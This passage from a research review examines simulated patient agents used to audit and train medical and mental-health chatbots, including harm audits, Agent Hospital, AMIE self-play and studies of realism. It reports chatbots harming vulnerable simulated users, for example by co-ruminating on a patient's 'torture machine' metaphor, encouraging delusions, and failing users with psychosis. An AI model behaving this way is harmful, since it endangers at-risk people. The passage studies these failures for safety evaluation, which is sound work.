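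The researchers planned four weekly sessions for each patient. Between sessions, they used a language model to write a diary of the patient's week and determine whether any of ten harms had occurred, including relapse, self-injury, dropping out of treatment and suicide. During sessions, they used other models to detect crises, such as a suicide plan or a loss of contact with reality, and to check whether the chatbot assessed the danger, tried to reduce it, recommended emergency services and called for a human.

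Each system treated 30 patients, and some personas appeared more than once. Two of the chatbots had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. For comparison, some patients read a US government booklet about drinking instead of talking to a chatbot.

| System | Harms between sessions | Simulated suicides | Severe psychological breakdowns in sessions |
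|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without counselling instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini with counselling instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT with counselling instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

A deliberately cruel chatbot served as a check on the method. All 30 of its simulated patients dropped out after one session, so the test can detect gross malpractice. More surprisingly, giving ChatGPT the counselling instructions increased the number of harms, although it reduced the number of simulated suicides. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant.

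The transcripts are more informative than the totals. When one simulated patient called their mind a "torture machine", Character.AI's Psychologist praised and developed the metaphor instead of questioning it. Steenstra and colleagues call this co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over a problem without moving towards a solution, and they blame it for many of the breakdowns.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, covered more conditions in less depth. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. These users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on and was worst with users who had psychosis or mania. Psychologically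 healthy users with the same aims met less of it, so the aims alone do not explain the results. Newer versions of most chatbots did better than older ones, but xAI's Grok did not improve.

Clinicians rated the realism of these exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average. But the agent playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure. Each conversation ended after ten turns or when the agent judged that it had succeeded. The results therefore do not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

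### Real failures and false alarms

When a chatbot fails with a patient agent, for example by encouraging a delusion, clinicians can read the transcript and judge whether the reply would be dangerous. Developers can also test whether the chatbot responds the same way to messages written by people. Steenstra and colleagues argue that such a failure can justify keeping a system away from patients even if the patient agent was not perfectly realistic.

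Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. If a chatbot gets through 300 independent conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence limit, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Even this limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones, and patient agents have only the problems their designers imagined, sometimes in stereotyped form. *VeriSim* has no setting for patients who ask their own questions or who open up as they come to trust the doctor. The patients in the alcohol study had at most four sessions, so the study could not detect harm that takes months to develop. Steenstra and colleagues accept that their method is not sufficient proof of safety. This limits how much such results can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

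Critics can also object that an unrealistic patient will produce false alarms. The booklet's results are a likely example. The booklet had the most harms of any condition in the table, and four of its 30 readers died by suicide. Across the five conditions, 13 of 150 simulated patients died by suicide within about a month, a rate far higher than in any ordinary group of outpatients. The model that wrote the diaries was told to select plausible harms from a list, which probably led it to choose too many. The totals are therefore poor estimates of real risk, and even the ranking is doubtful. The co-rumination in the transcripts is still worth investigating, because the chatbot's replies do not depend on the events later invented in the diaries.

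Scoring can also count reasonable care as an error. In one of *VeriSim*'s sample failures, a 54-year-old woman having a panic attack insists that it is a heart attack. She has chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath, and says her mother had a heart attack at 60. The doctor agent orders heart tests but adds that severe anxiety can cause the same symptoms. The researchers count this as a misdiagnosis, but many careful doctors would have done the same.

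Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may overstate the harm from biased patients. Their patient agent never wavers in its belief, and it uses textbook phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Many real patients are less certain, and some are right. If a developer responded to these results by training a chatbot to resist all disagreement, that could make it worse for patients who are right about their condition. Manoranjan and colleagues included patients with correct beliefs, which makes it possible to check for this problem.

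Repeating a test with a different patient agent can expose some false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues first used Anthropic models to play the user and judge the replies, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated safest, scoring 1.02 for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. When OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced them in both roles, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. This was still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the first test, so favouritism between related models is unlikely to explain the result. But different language models can share mistaken ideas about how patients behave, which comparing them would not reveal.

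## Training AI doctors on simulated consultations

Simulated consultations can also train a doctor agent. A program generates thousands of patients with assigned diseases, has the agent treat them, and uses the agent's right and wrong answers to improve it. Agent Hospital, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, leaves the model unchanged and gives it notes on past cases to consult. Google instead retrains its model, AMIE, on the conversations. Either way, the agent can learn only from the kinds of patient the program generates.

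### Agent Hospital

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Hospital*, built a virtual hospital with 14 doctor agents and four nurse agents. The first version covered eight respiratory diseases, from the common cold to Covid-19. A patient goes through it in six steps:

1. A healthy resident wakes up with a disease that the program picks at random. GPT-3.5 writes the full medical record, including symptoms, test results and the correct treatment, based on a textbook's account of the disease.
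2. A nurse agent hears the symptoms and sends the patient to a department.
3. The doctor agent hears the symptoms and chooses one of 16 tests.
4. It sees the result and chooses one of the eight diseases.
5. It chooses a treatment plan for mild, moderate or severe illness.
6. A language model predicts whether the patient recovers. Patients who get worse come back the next day.

The program wrote the patient's record, so it already has the right answer at each step and nobody has to label the cases by hand. When the doctor agent is right, the program stores the case and the agent's reasoning in a library of records. When the agent is wrong, it compares its answer with the correct one and writes a general lesson. It then retries the case with the lesson in its instructions, and the program keeps the lesson only if the new answer is right. For each later patient, the program finds the three most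 similar records and lessons, drops any lessons that look unhelpful and adds the rest to the agent's instructions.

The researchers generated 10,000 patients for training. GPT-3.5 began with less than 40% accuracy on each of the three tasks. With both stores, its best results were 95.6% for diagnosis, 88% for choosing a test and 77.6% for treatment. On US licensing exam questions about respiratory disease, GPT-4 answered 93.06% correctly with the stores and 86.11% without them. The abstract says the exam result took "around ten thousand" simulated patients, though the experiment used lessons from 8,000.

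A January 2025 revision by Li, Lai and colleagues covers 339 diseases in 32 departments and adds an agent that checks each generated patient against a medical knowledge base. After training, GPT-3.5's accuracy on rheumatic heart disease, a form of heart valve damage, rose from 9% to 82%. In the respiratory department, most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 of 50,000 patients.

### AMIE's self-play

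*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained a language model called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to hold diagnostic conversations. Transcripts of 98,919 real consultations were available, but they covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and were full of interruptions and ambiguous language. The researchers therefore added simulated conversations about 5,230 conditions.

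AMIE starts by writing a vignette. A search engine supplies 60 passages on who gets a condition, what its symptoms are and how doctors manage it, and a second model discards the irrelevant ones. AMIE uses the rest to create a patient with a medical history, a diagnosis, a management plan and some questions for the doctor. It then plays the doctor agent, the moderator and the patient agent, which answers truthfully.

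AMIE also plays a critic, which is given the diagnosis and gives the doctor agent feedback on its accuracy, empathy and professionalism. The doctor agent then restarts the consultation with the same patient, with access to the earlier conversation. It repeats this twice, and the researchers call this process the inner loop.

Each round of the outer loop starts with 11,686 conversations. The program discards those in which the doctor agent failed to find the right diagnosis. The researchers then fine-tune AMIE on the rest, which means adjusting the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the lines in those conversations. The new version plays all the parts in the next round.

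The critic's feedback makes the filter less strict than it looks. If the feedback hints at the diagnosis, the doctor agent can diagnose correctly on the next attempt without asking better questions, and the conversation still becomes training material.

Tu and colleagues report that the inner loop improved the quality of the simulated conversations, as scored by a judge model whose ratings agreed well with specialists' ratings. It is harder to tell how much self-play improved AMIE's work with people, because AMIE also trained on exam questions, summaries of medical notes and 89,027 of the real conversations. Its results with patient actors, covered in a later section, reflect all of this training.

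### MedAgentSim and OpenHospital

In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Simulations for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal (2025) criticized earlier hospital simulations for giving the doctor agent a complete report on the patient. In their system, MedAgentSim, the doctor agent has to get this information by asking questions and ordering tests, as in AgentClinic.

MedAgentSim also keeps one store of correctly diagnosed cases and another of lessons from mistakes. After a wrong diagnosis, the doctor agent reflects and tries again. If the second answer is also wrong, the program discards the case, so neither store includes the cases that were hardest for the agent.

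On 106 cases adapted from exam questions, the two stores raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 model from 59.4% to 65.1%, a gain of six correct diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning and a vote among several doctor agents then added another six. Those two techniques do not depend on past patients, so learning from experience accounted for only part of the improvement.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier simulations used "textbook" patients with clear symptoms. *OpenHospital*'s 12,000 simulated patients include people with rare diseases and people with two diseases at once. DeepSeek-v3.1 wrote the cases, and a Qwen model played both patients and doctors. GPT-5.2 checked the cases for medical consistency and gave them an average score of 4.41 out of 5.

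The doctor agents in OpenHospital reflected on each case after treating it. Over 22 batches of about 500 patients, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%. They also ordered fewer unnecessary tests, with the share of orders that matched the reference list rising from 45.05% to 61.31%. These gains are much smaller than Agent Hospital's, probably in part because the agents faced harder cases and had to draw out the facts themselves.

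Zhang (2026), in *MedEvoEval*, examined whether stored experience helps with cases outside the training set. A doctor agent built up its stores over 500 simulated consultations and then saw 200 new patients. With the stores, it needed 0.915 fewer turns per consultation, and its utility score rose by 0.0483. Zhang calculates utility as

U = 0.6S − 0.2(T/10) − 0.1(E/3) − 0.1R

where S is the quality of the diagnosis, evidence and plan from 0 to 1, T is the number of turns, E is the number of tests and R is the share of test requests that returned nothing. The saved turns alone account for about 0.018 of the increase, so the doctor agent became somewhat quicker and, at most, slightly better at medicine. Even this may overstate how well the experience carried over, because the agent went on adding to its stores during the 200 new cases.

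### Learning medicine or learning the generator

A doctor agent that improves by treating generated patients may be learning medicine or just the way one language model portrays disease. An example in the revised Agent Hospital paper shows how hard it is to tell the difference. The patient generator's knowledge base included the fact that shingles is more common after 50, and the generator used it to make a patient with shingles 55 years old. The doctor agent later diagnosed him using a stored rule that people over 50 are likely to get shingles. The rule is true, but the agent had only recovered a fact that the researchers had put into the simulation.

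The doctor agent can also learn the generator's mistakes. The first Agent Hospital paper presents as a success the case of a patient who has had a dry cough, a dry mouth and throat discomfort for two weeks. The three most similar records all had a diagnosis of chronic bronchitis, and the agent had stored a lesson favouring chronic bronchitis over a common cold. It diagnosed chronic bronchitis, which matched the patient's record. But doctors normally use that term for a cough with phlegm that lasts at least three months a year for two years in a row. The agent's score rose because it had learned to use the term as GPT-3.5 did.

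A patient generator can mislead a doctor agent by leaving out unusual patients, even if it makes no false statements. In an invented example, the generator gives every heart attack patient chest pain and every indigestion patient nausea without chest pain, but 30 of every 100 real heart attack patients have only nausea and shortness of breath. Before training on the generated cases, the doctor agent recognizes half of these 30, because its underlying model was trained on text describing such cases.

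After 10,000 simulated patients, the agent's library holds thousands of heart attacks, all with chest pain, and thousands of nauseated patients, all with indigestion. When a real patient arrives with nausea and a heart attack, the most similar records all point to indigestion. If the agent follows them, the results look like this:

| Heart attacks that the doctor agent recognizes | Before training | After training |
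|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, all with chest pain | 86 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Real patients with chest pain | 60 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Real patients without chest pain | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All real patients | 75 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The agent now scores 14 points higher in simulation but misses five more real heart attacks than before. Training it on another million patients from the same generator would not help, because none would have a heart attack without chest pain. A real model might be misled less easily, since it could still use what it had learned from text before the simulation, but the simulated score would not show whether it did.

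Developers can make the generator produce more varied patients. For example, AMIE's web searches target a range of symptoms and backgrounds for each condition. But developers need data from real patients to know what share of simulated heart attack patients should have no chest pain. Quality checks can make the simulated patients less representative if the checking agent rejects unusual patients because the knowledge base describes only typical ones.

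How often each disease appears in the training data also matters. Agent Hospital's first training set had almost equal numbers of patients with each of the eight diseases, and a third of them were severely ill. AMIE's program generated four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, so 79% of the conversations were about the less common conditions. This is a sensible way to teach a model about diseases missing from its real transcripts, but a doctor agent that took those proportions as normal would suspect rare diseases far too often.

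When one model writes, acts out and grades the cases, its errors are especially hard to detect. Suppose AMIE has wrongly learned that a certain symptom rules out a disease. It will leave the symptom out of the vignettes for that disease, reject the disease as the doctor whenever a patient has the symptom, and approve that decision as the critic. The search results might correct the error when AMIE writes the vignette, but no later step brings in outside information.

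Both teams compare their methods to AlphaGo Zero or the game of Go, in which a program can become superhuman by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, but a simulated patient's diagnosis is judged only against the vignette, which can be wrong. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that success is harder to define in medical conversation than in Go. They also say that their simulated patients did not capture the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations, and that AMIE had significant difficulty with simulated patients who had low English literacy.

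Using different models for different parts, as OpenHospital does, should catch some individual errors, though probably not those that the models share.

### What exam questions can show

Li and colleagues' main reply is that the training also helped on exam questions, which people wrote without knowledge of the simulation. An agent that had learned only GPT-3.5's quirks should not have improved on them. This is real evidence, but the 93.06% score comes from 72 questions, and the doctor agent had help from more than simulated patients. For the exam, the researchers replaced its library of simulated cases with practice questions that a language model had written from the Merck Manuals (a medical reference work) and a medical news site.

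| What GPT-4 had available | Correct answers out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 62 |
| Lessons from simulated patients | 65 |
| Practice questions from medical texts | 66 |
| Both | 67 |

The lessons from simulated patients added three correct answers on their own, but only one when GPT-4 already had the practice questions. MedAgents, a rival method in which several agents discuss each question, got 66 right. Even the full gain of five could be luck. If GPT-4 with both the lessons and the practice questions kept all its earlier correct answers and added five more, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time.

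The number of simulated patients also had no consistent effect. With lessons from 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 patients, GPT-4 answered 66, 64, 65 and 67 questions correctly. The researchers stopped at 8,000 because the score was then higher than every rival's. Choosing the stopping point by the score probably makes the method look slightly better than it would on new questions.

The 2025 version used all 1,273 questions in the exam set and reports that the trained agents beat three other methods when all ran on GPT-4o. This largely answers the objection about sample size. But the agents had again both read medical textbooks and treated simulated patients, so the result does not show how much the simulation alone helped.

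A larger exam would still miss the failure in the heart attack example, because exam writers, like generators, tend to produce recognizable cases. If nearly all the heart attack questions mentioned chest pain, the trained agent would do better on the exam while missing more real heart attacks. As Zhang notes, exam questions also don't test how well an agent questions a patient, which self-play is meant to teach. A better test would use the records of real patients whom doctors had followed long enough to confirm the diagnosis, and report results separately for typical and unusual patients.

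### From simulated patients to a Beijing hospital

The Tsinghua group has since moved its agents into clinics. In December 2024, the 42 AI doctors in its test version still saw only simulated patients, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *This Hospital in Beijing to Introduce AI Doctors Next Year* (2024). Tsinghua University then inaugurated the hospital and announced a pilot at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital. The public platform, launched in June 2025, also helps patients organize their records and choose a department (Wei, *AI HEALTHCARE SOLUTIONS MAKE PROGRESS, BUT CAUTION URGED*, 2025). By February 2026, trials were under way in six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, and the group had opened the system to the general public (Wei, *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny*, 2026).

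*已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026) describes how doctors use the system. A doctor's AI assistant starts as an agent trained on simulated patients, then keeps learning from that doctor's reasoning and habits. During a consultation, it follows the conversation, drafts the medical record and suggests tests, diagnoses and treatments. More than 40 doctors were using the system in July 2026, and one neurologist, Wang Ye, had seen over 1,400 real patients with an assistant's help. The system was still in restricted testing, and human doctors made every medical decision.

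Tairex, a company that grew out of the Tsinghua institute, is now promoting the technology more widely. Its virtual world contains millions of simulated patients, and its AI doctors score over 96% on the exam benchmark, according to 马 (2026), in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体*. With scores that high, the exam can measure little further benefit from simulated training.

The hospital figures suggest that the assistants are useful, but they do not measure diagnostic skill. Doctors worked 30% more efficiently, though most of that gain could come from faster note-taking, which does not require training on simulated patients. After an assistant had worked on 200 cases, its doctor accepted more than 90% of its suggestions. By then the assistant had adapted to the doctor's habits, and the doctor could see its suggestions before deciding, so they could have agreed on wrong answers.

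The group could measure the effect of simulated training directly by running two assistants on the same real consultations, one with experience from the virtual hospital and one without. Doctors who did not know which assistant made which suggestions could then compare both sets with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

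## How closely simulated patients resemble real ones

Several teams have examined how closely patient agents talk and behave like real patients. Most of the agents' individual lines would pass for a real patient's, but the agents tend to talk too much, improve too quickly and resemble one another too closely.

### Asking people to judge transcripts

The simplest check is to show conversations to clinicians. For *GPAgentBench-2K*, physicians audited 32 conversations, two from each of the 16 models that had played the doctor. In each pair, one patient had an ordinary persona, and the other had a poor memory, was disoriented, or both. GPT-4o-mini played all the patients.

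To score realism, the audit asked physicians about each line, "Could this turn plausibly have been said by a real patient?" They answered yes for 93.8% of lines, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. They also judged that the agent had kept to its persona in 87.5% of conversations.

Even if only 6.2% of patient lines are implausible, a conversation with five patient lines has a 27% chance of containing at least one, assuming they occur at random. The audit's score for consistency with the medical record is slightly inflated, because the physicians had to count greetings and other lines without medical content as consistent.

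*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers could tell simulated patients from human ones. Fifty psychology students read 20 dialogues, half with GPT-4o as the patient and half with a person. They identified only 42% of the GPT-4o dialogues, which is worse than guessing, but mainly because they called most dialogues human, whatever the source.

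Half the students received a hint that computers write more formally and leave out words such as "um". Without the hint, students judged 68% of GPT-4o's dialogues and 78% of the human ones to be human. With it, the figures were 48% and 85%. The hint more than tripled the gap, so the agent's speech differed noticeably from a person's. Clinicians who listen to patients every day might notice the difference without a hint.

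### Plausible lines and unrealistic populations

Checking that a real patient could have given each answer does not show whether simulated patients give such answers as often as real ones do. Suppose that 100 patient agents are asked about alcohol, and each gives an exact and honest figure. A physician would rate every answer as realistic, since some patients do reply that way. But if 40 of 100 real patients understate their drinking, a doctor agent that never asks a follow-up question would do well in the simulation and miss many heavy drinkers in a clinic.

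*The Average Patient* (2026) used psychiatric questionnaires to measure the problem. One of them, the PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep and low mood, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers had 17 language models fill it in as patients with mild to severe depression. They compared the models' answers with those of 41,714 adults in a US health survey, matching models and people by total score.

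A total score of 18 can come from nine moderate symptoms, or from six severe symptoms with the other three absent. Real people report many different combinations, while the models almost always spread the total over every symptom. At totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real people.

To measure variety, the researchers took pairs of respondents with the same total score and added up the differences between their answers. Two people who each have six severe symptoms, four of them in common, differ by 12 points, while two people who answer 2 to every question differ by 0. By this measure, one model's responses varied 3.0 to 8.6 times less than those of real people. Patient agents can also distort a population by stereotyping demographic groups, but these agents were too similar even when the persona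 specified only a severity.

The researchers' explanation is that a model told only "moderate depression" gives each symptom the level typical of moderate depression. They express the limit on variety as

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σ H(each answer | persona)

where H is entropy, a measure of variation in bits, and I is the amount of information from the persona that reaches the answers. Variety can therefore come only from the personas or from randomness in individual answers. A persona that names one of four severities supplies at most two bits. Randomness adds little, because each answer had an average entropy of only 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people.

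More detailed instructions helped only partly. The table gives the median for seven models.

| What the model received | Variety, as a share of that among real people with the same totals |
|---|---|
| A severity | 16% |
| A severity and a biography | 23% |
| A severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| Client descriptions from CACTUS, a published simulator | 39% |
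| Personas from TalkDep, another published simulator | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

Larger models and models that reason at length did not solve the problem either. Adding random noise could make the answers as varied as real ones, but it removed most of their remaining resemblance to how symptoms occur together in real patients.

The most effective way to make simulated patients more varied was to give the model a real person's symptom profile and have it choose only the wording. In simulated interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original profiles.

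Too little variety among simulated patients can make a test useless. The researchers built an assessment agent that interviewed patient agents and recorded their symptoms. With patients based on real profiles, it correctly recorded about 96% to 98% of symptoms as present or absent. An agent that always marked every symptom as present would have scored about 81%. Patients based only on a severity level had almost every symptom, so the two agents would have scored about the same on them.

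People who pretend to be ill don't seem to have this fault to the same degree. In a study of a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, 39 uninjured students were asked to fake an injury for a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often. The study is small, but it gives some support to using actors as a standard of comparison, as most studies of patients' speech have to do.

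Outside medicine, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in behavior between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

### Comparing agents with human speech

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared the conversations of simulated patients with depression to human conversations. The study ran seven language models in two published simulators. PATIENT-Ψ builds each patient from a map of linked beliefs, emotions and behaviours, while Roleplay-doh has the agent follow rules based on experts' feedback. Each agent received a profile drawn from one of the human conversations and talked to a therapist played by a language model for up to 16 turns.

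The human patients averaged 18 words per message, while the agents averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the model and simulator. Hoang and colleagues also measured repetition by counting how many words a patient used, on average, before the share of different words fell to 0.72. "I don't know, I just feel tired, I feel" reaches that point at the ninth word, because only six of the nine are different. A lower score means more repetition. People with depression often repeat words and ideas, and the human patients had lower and more varied scores than almost all the agents.

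The agents also made progress too fast. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still giving a repetitive account of their problem with little reflection. Most agents moved on at around the third turn and soon described new insights. The agents' mood also shifted predictably from negative to positive, while 30% to 50% of the human patients sounded neutral at any turn. Testing a therapy chatbot on such agents could make it look better than it is, because the simulated patients would seem to improve almost regardless of what it said.

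The agents' therapist was a language model, which may explain some of this progress. The findings held when the researchers used a different therapist, but it was also a language model.

More capable models did not reliably simulate patients better. Hoang and colleagues combined their measures into a score out of 100. The small Llama 3.1 8B model scored highest, with 61.8 in the PATIENT-Ψ simulator. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored higher than the larger gpt-oss-120b in both simulators. The researchers suspect that larger models' replies are too coherent and self-aware to sound like those of patients.

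To check the ranking, they asked 20 mental health professionals which of two excerpts sounded more like a real patient. The majority agreed with the ranking in 92% of comparisons. However, the excerpts came from agents at least four places apart, so the result does not show that the ranking can separate agents with similar scores.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on respiratory cases. It avoided the therapist problem by having each model reply to the same 1,095 doctor's lines, taken from 21 recorded interviews with people playing patients. The researchers could then compare each reply with what the person had said at that point.

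One measure was similarity of meaning. A program turns each reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human replies.

The researchers used the same technique to measure how closely a reply followed the doctor's question. People's replies scored 0.60 and the models' scored between 0.67 and 0.73, so the models kept closer to the question. Higher scores were therefore less human-like, and a doctor agent that gets such replies has less irrelevant talk to sort through. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most human-like model with one embedding program, and Mixtral was the most human-like with another.

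No model came closest to people on every measure. People averaged 12.9 words per reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2 and Mixtral 89.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people in how often it repeated words, but its replies were longer. All ten models used fewer interjections, which include hesitations and fillers, than people did.

The models also gave fewer emotionally neutral replies than the people, by 18 percentage points on average, and expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. This does not necessarily make the models less realistic, because the people were resident doctors playing patients. A healthy doctor describing a made-up cough may show less fear than a real patient who has coughed for weeks. The same doctors supplied the "human" dialogues in the experiment with psychology students.

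The reference conversations in PSI-Bench were also acted or written by crowd workers. Both studies found that most agents were wordier than people, less repetitive and less often neutral. These differences between agents and people are probably real, since the studies covered different illnesses and used different human references, but neither study shows how large they would be with actual patients.

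### How students perform with a patient agent

Another approach is to test whether an interviewer performs equally well with an agent and a person. Yanagita (2026) did this in a randomized crossover trial with 48 fifth-year medical students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan. The students interviewed patients with depression and appendicitis, once by typing to GPT-4o and once by talking to a physician who played the patient. The order was random, and at least three days separated the two sessions.

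Two specialists rated the interviews. The students averaged 23.9 points with the human and 22.7 with the agent, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They were equally satisfied with both and rated their own engagement slightly higher with the agent (6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8).

The whole difference can't be attributed to the agent, because the format also changed. The students typed to GPT-4o but spoke to the physician, and the hospital kept chat logs of one and videos of the other. A student who waits while a depressed patient struggles to answer may earn credit on video, but the pause would mean little in a chat log. Yanagita names the text format and the lack of nonverbal cues as possible causes of the difference.

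Adding two conditions, a physician who types and a patient agent that speaks, could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the agent. If students also averaged 22.7 with the typing physician, the format would explain the difference. If they averaged 23.9, the agent would be the more likely cause.

The format matters less when testing a chatbot, because its real users will also type. A patient agent should then be compared with a person who types. The trial also did not measure whether practice with the agent improved the students' later work with real patients.

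### Making patient agents more lifelike

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and lack of variety as the most common problems with patient agents. The simplest fix for oversharing is to tell the agent to say less. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) instructed its agent to be vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. Clinicians found this agent more realistic than the original.

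Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions*, started from the conversations of 150 real patients at a gastroenterology clinic in China. They found that most models were too formal and emotionally flat, so they divided the writing of each reply into three stages:

1. The model settles the medical facts and how much of them the patient remembers.
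2. It adds a communication style that fits the patient's personality and mood.
3. It adjusts the wording to the patient's memory, medical understanding and fluency.

The gains were small. For Qwen2.5-72B, naturalness rose from 3.914 to 3.970 out of 5, as scored by a smaller model from the same family. Word overlap with the reference replies rose from 0.201 to 0.205 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap is weak evidence of poor realism, since two real patients would answer the same question in different words.

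Some of the reference replies were also synthetic. To balance the mix of personas, the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B to expand the 150 patients to 591 cases, so the model wrote about three quarters of them. Of the seven models tested without the staged method, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest word overlap with the reference replies, possibly because it had written many of those replies.

Instructions work poorly for some conditions, such as dementia, in which the way a person speaks is itself a symptom. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, changed the model's internal calculations instead. They collected paired examples of impaired and healthy speech and recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for each. The average difference between the two gave them a "steering vector" for a problem such as memory loss. While the model writes a reply, the program sometimes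 adds this vector to its internal state:

h′ = h + z·v

Here h is the internal state, v is the steering vector scaled to a fixed strength, and z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The program redraws z for every token (a word or part of a word). The vector affects about one token in five when s is 0.2, and the patient seems mildly impaired, while at 0.8 it affects about four in five.

Steering made the simulated patient's intended problem easier to recognize. When GPT-5 played the therapist, human judges recognized the problem in 84% of conversations with the steered agent, compared with 68% for the best agents that relied on instructions alone. The improvement in realism was smaller. Judges gave the steered agent 3.96 out of 5 for authenticity and the best alternative 3.83. With human therapists, the scores were almost equal, at 3.94 and 3.91.

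These scores do not show that the agent speaks like someone with dementia. A language model wrote the paired examples because suitable clinical recordings were scarce, so the vector represents how that model portrays memory loss. The judges were volunteers from among the researchers' group and academic colleagues. If they pictured memory loss the same way, they would rate a stereotype as authentic.

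### The shortage of recorded consultations

Conversations with patients are private, so researchers usually use actors, crowd workers or other language models instead. Medical records are easier to obtain, but they contain a clinician's summary. GPAgentBench-2K drew on 2,428 real cases and still had to add each patient's personality, memory and way of speaking.

A few teams have compared simulated patients with real ones. *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits* (2026) compared how often each language trait appeared in a simulated patient's replies and in transcripts of real autism assessments. The simulated patient's rates were off by 0.133 on average, just inside the researchers' limit of 0.15. Its replies scored 0.400 for similarity in meaning to the real patients' replies, exactly the minimum the researchers had set.

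Small collections also make it hard to measure how common a behaviour is. If one patient in ten hides a symptom at first, 21 transcripts would contain about two such patients and have an 11% chance of containing none. The 150 patients in the gastroenterology study would include about 15, but all from one specialty. Even the far larger collection that Google used to train AMIE left out most conditions.

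Questionnaires are far more plentiful than transcripts, so they provide the best evidence about variety. Hospitals could count how often patients mention a symptom before the doctor asks, change their account or understate their drinking, and publish the totals without releasing any transcripts. Developers could then use those rates in their simulated patients instead of guessing.

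## Experiments that give people and simulated people the same task

Researchers can measure predictive validity directly by giving people and patient agents the same task and comparing the results. In a University of Oxford trial of medical chatbots, patient agents did better than people, and their results gave little indication of which cases people would find hard. Studies of hospital discharge summaries and customer service also found large gaps between simulated and real people, though results from some simulated customers came close to predicting how often real ones would succeed.

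### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The University of Oxford describes it as the largest user study of its kind (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults from an online panel and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group of 340 used GPT-4o, another of 343 used Llama 3, and a third of 314 used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group of 301 used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

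Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about patients with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each vignette included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details to mention.

Participants chose one of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice. A disposition was correct if it matched the three doctors' unanimous answer. A list of conditions was correct if at least one condition matched a list that four other doctors had drawn up. Each participant worked on up to two vignettes, and each group gave 600 responses.

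When the models received the whole vignette and answered alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which did not use the models, chose the right disposition about as often as the people who did. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in roughly 47% of cases.

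### Where the information was lost

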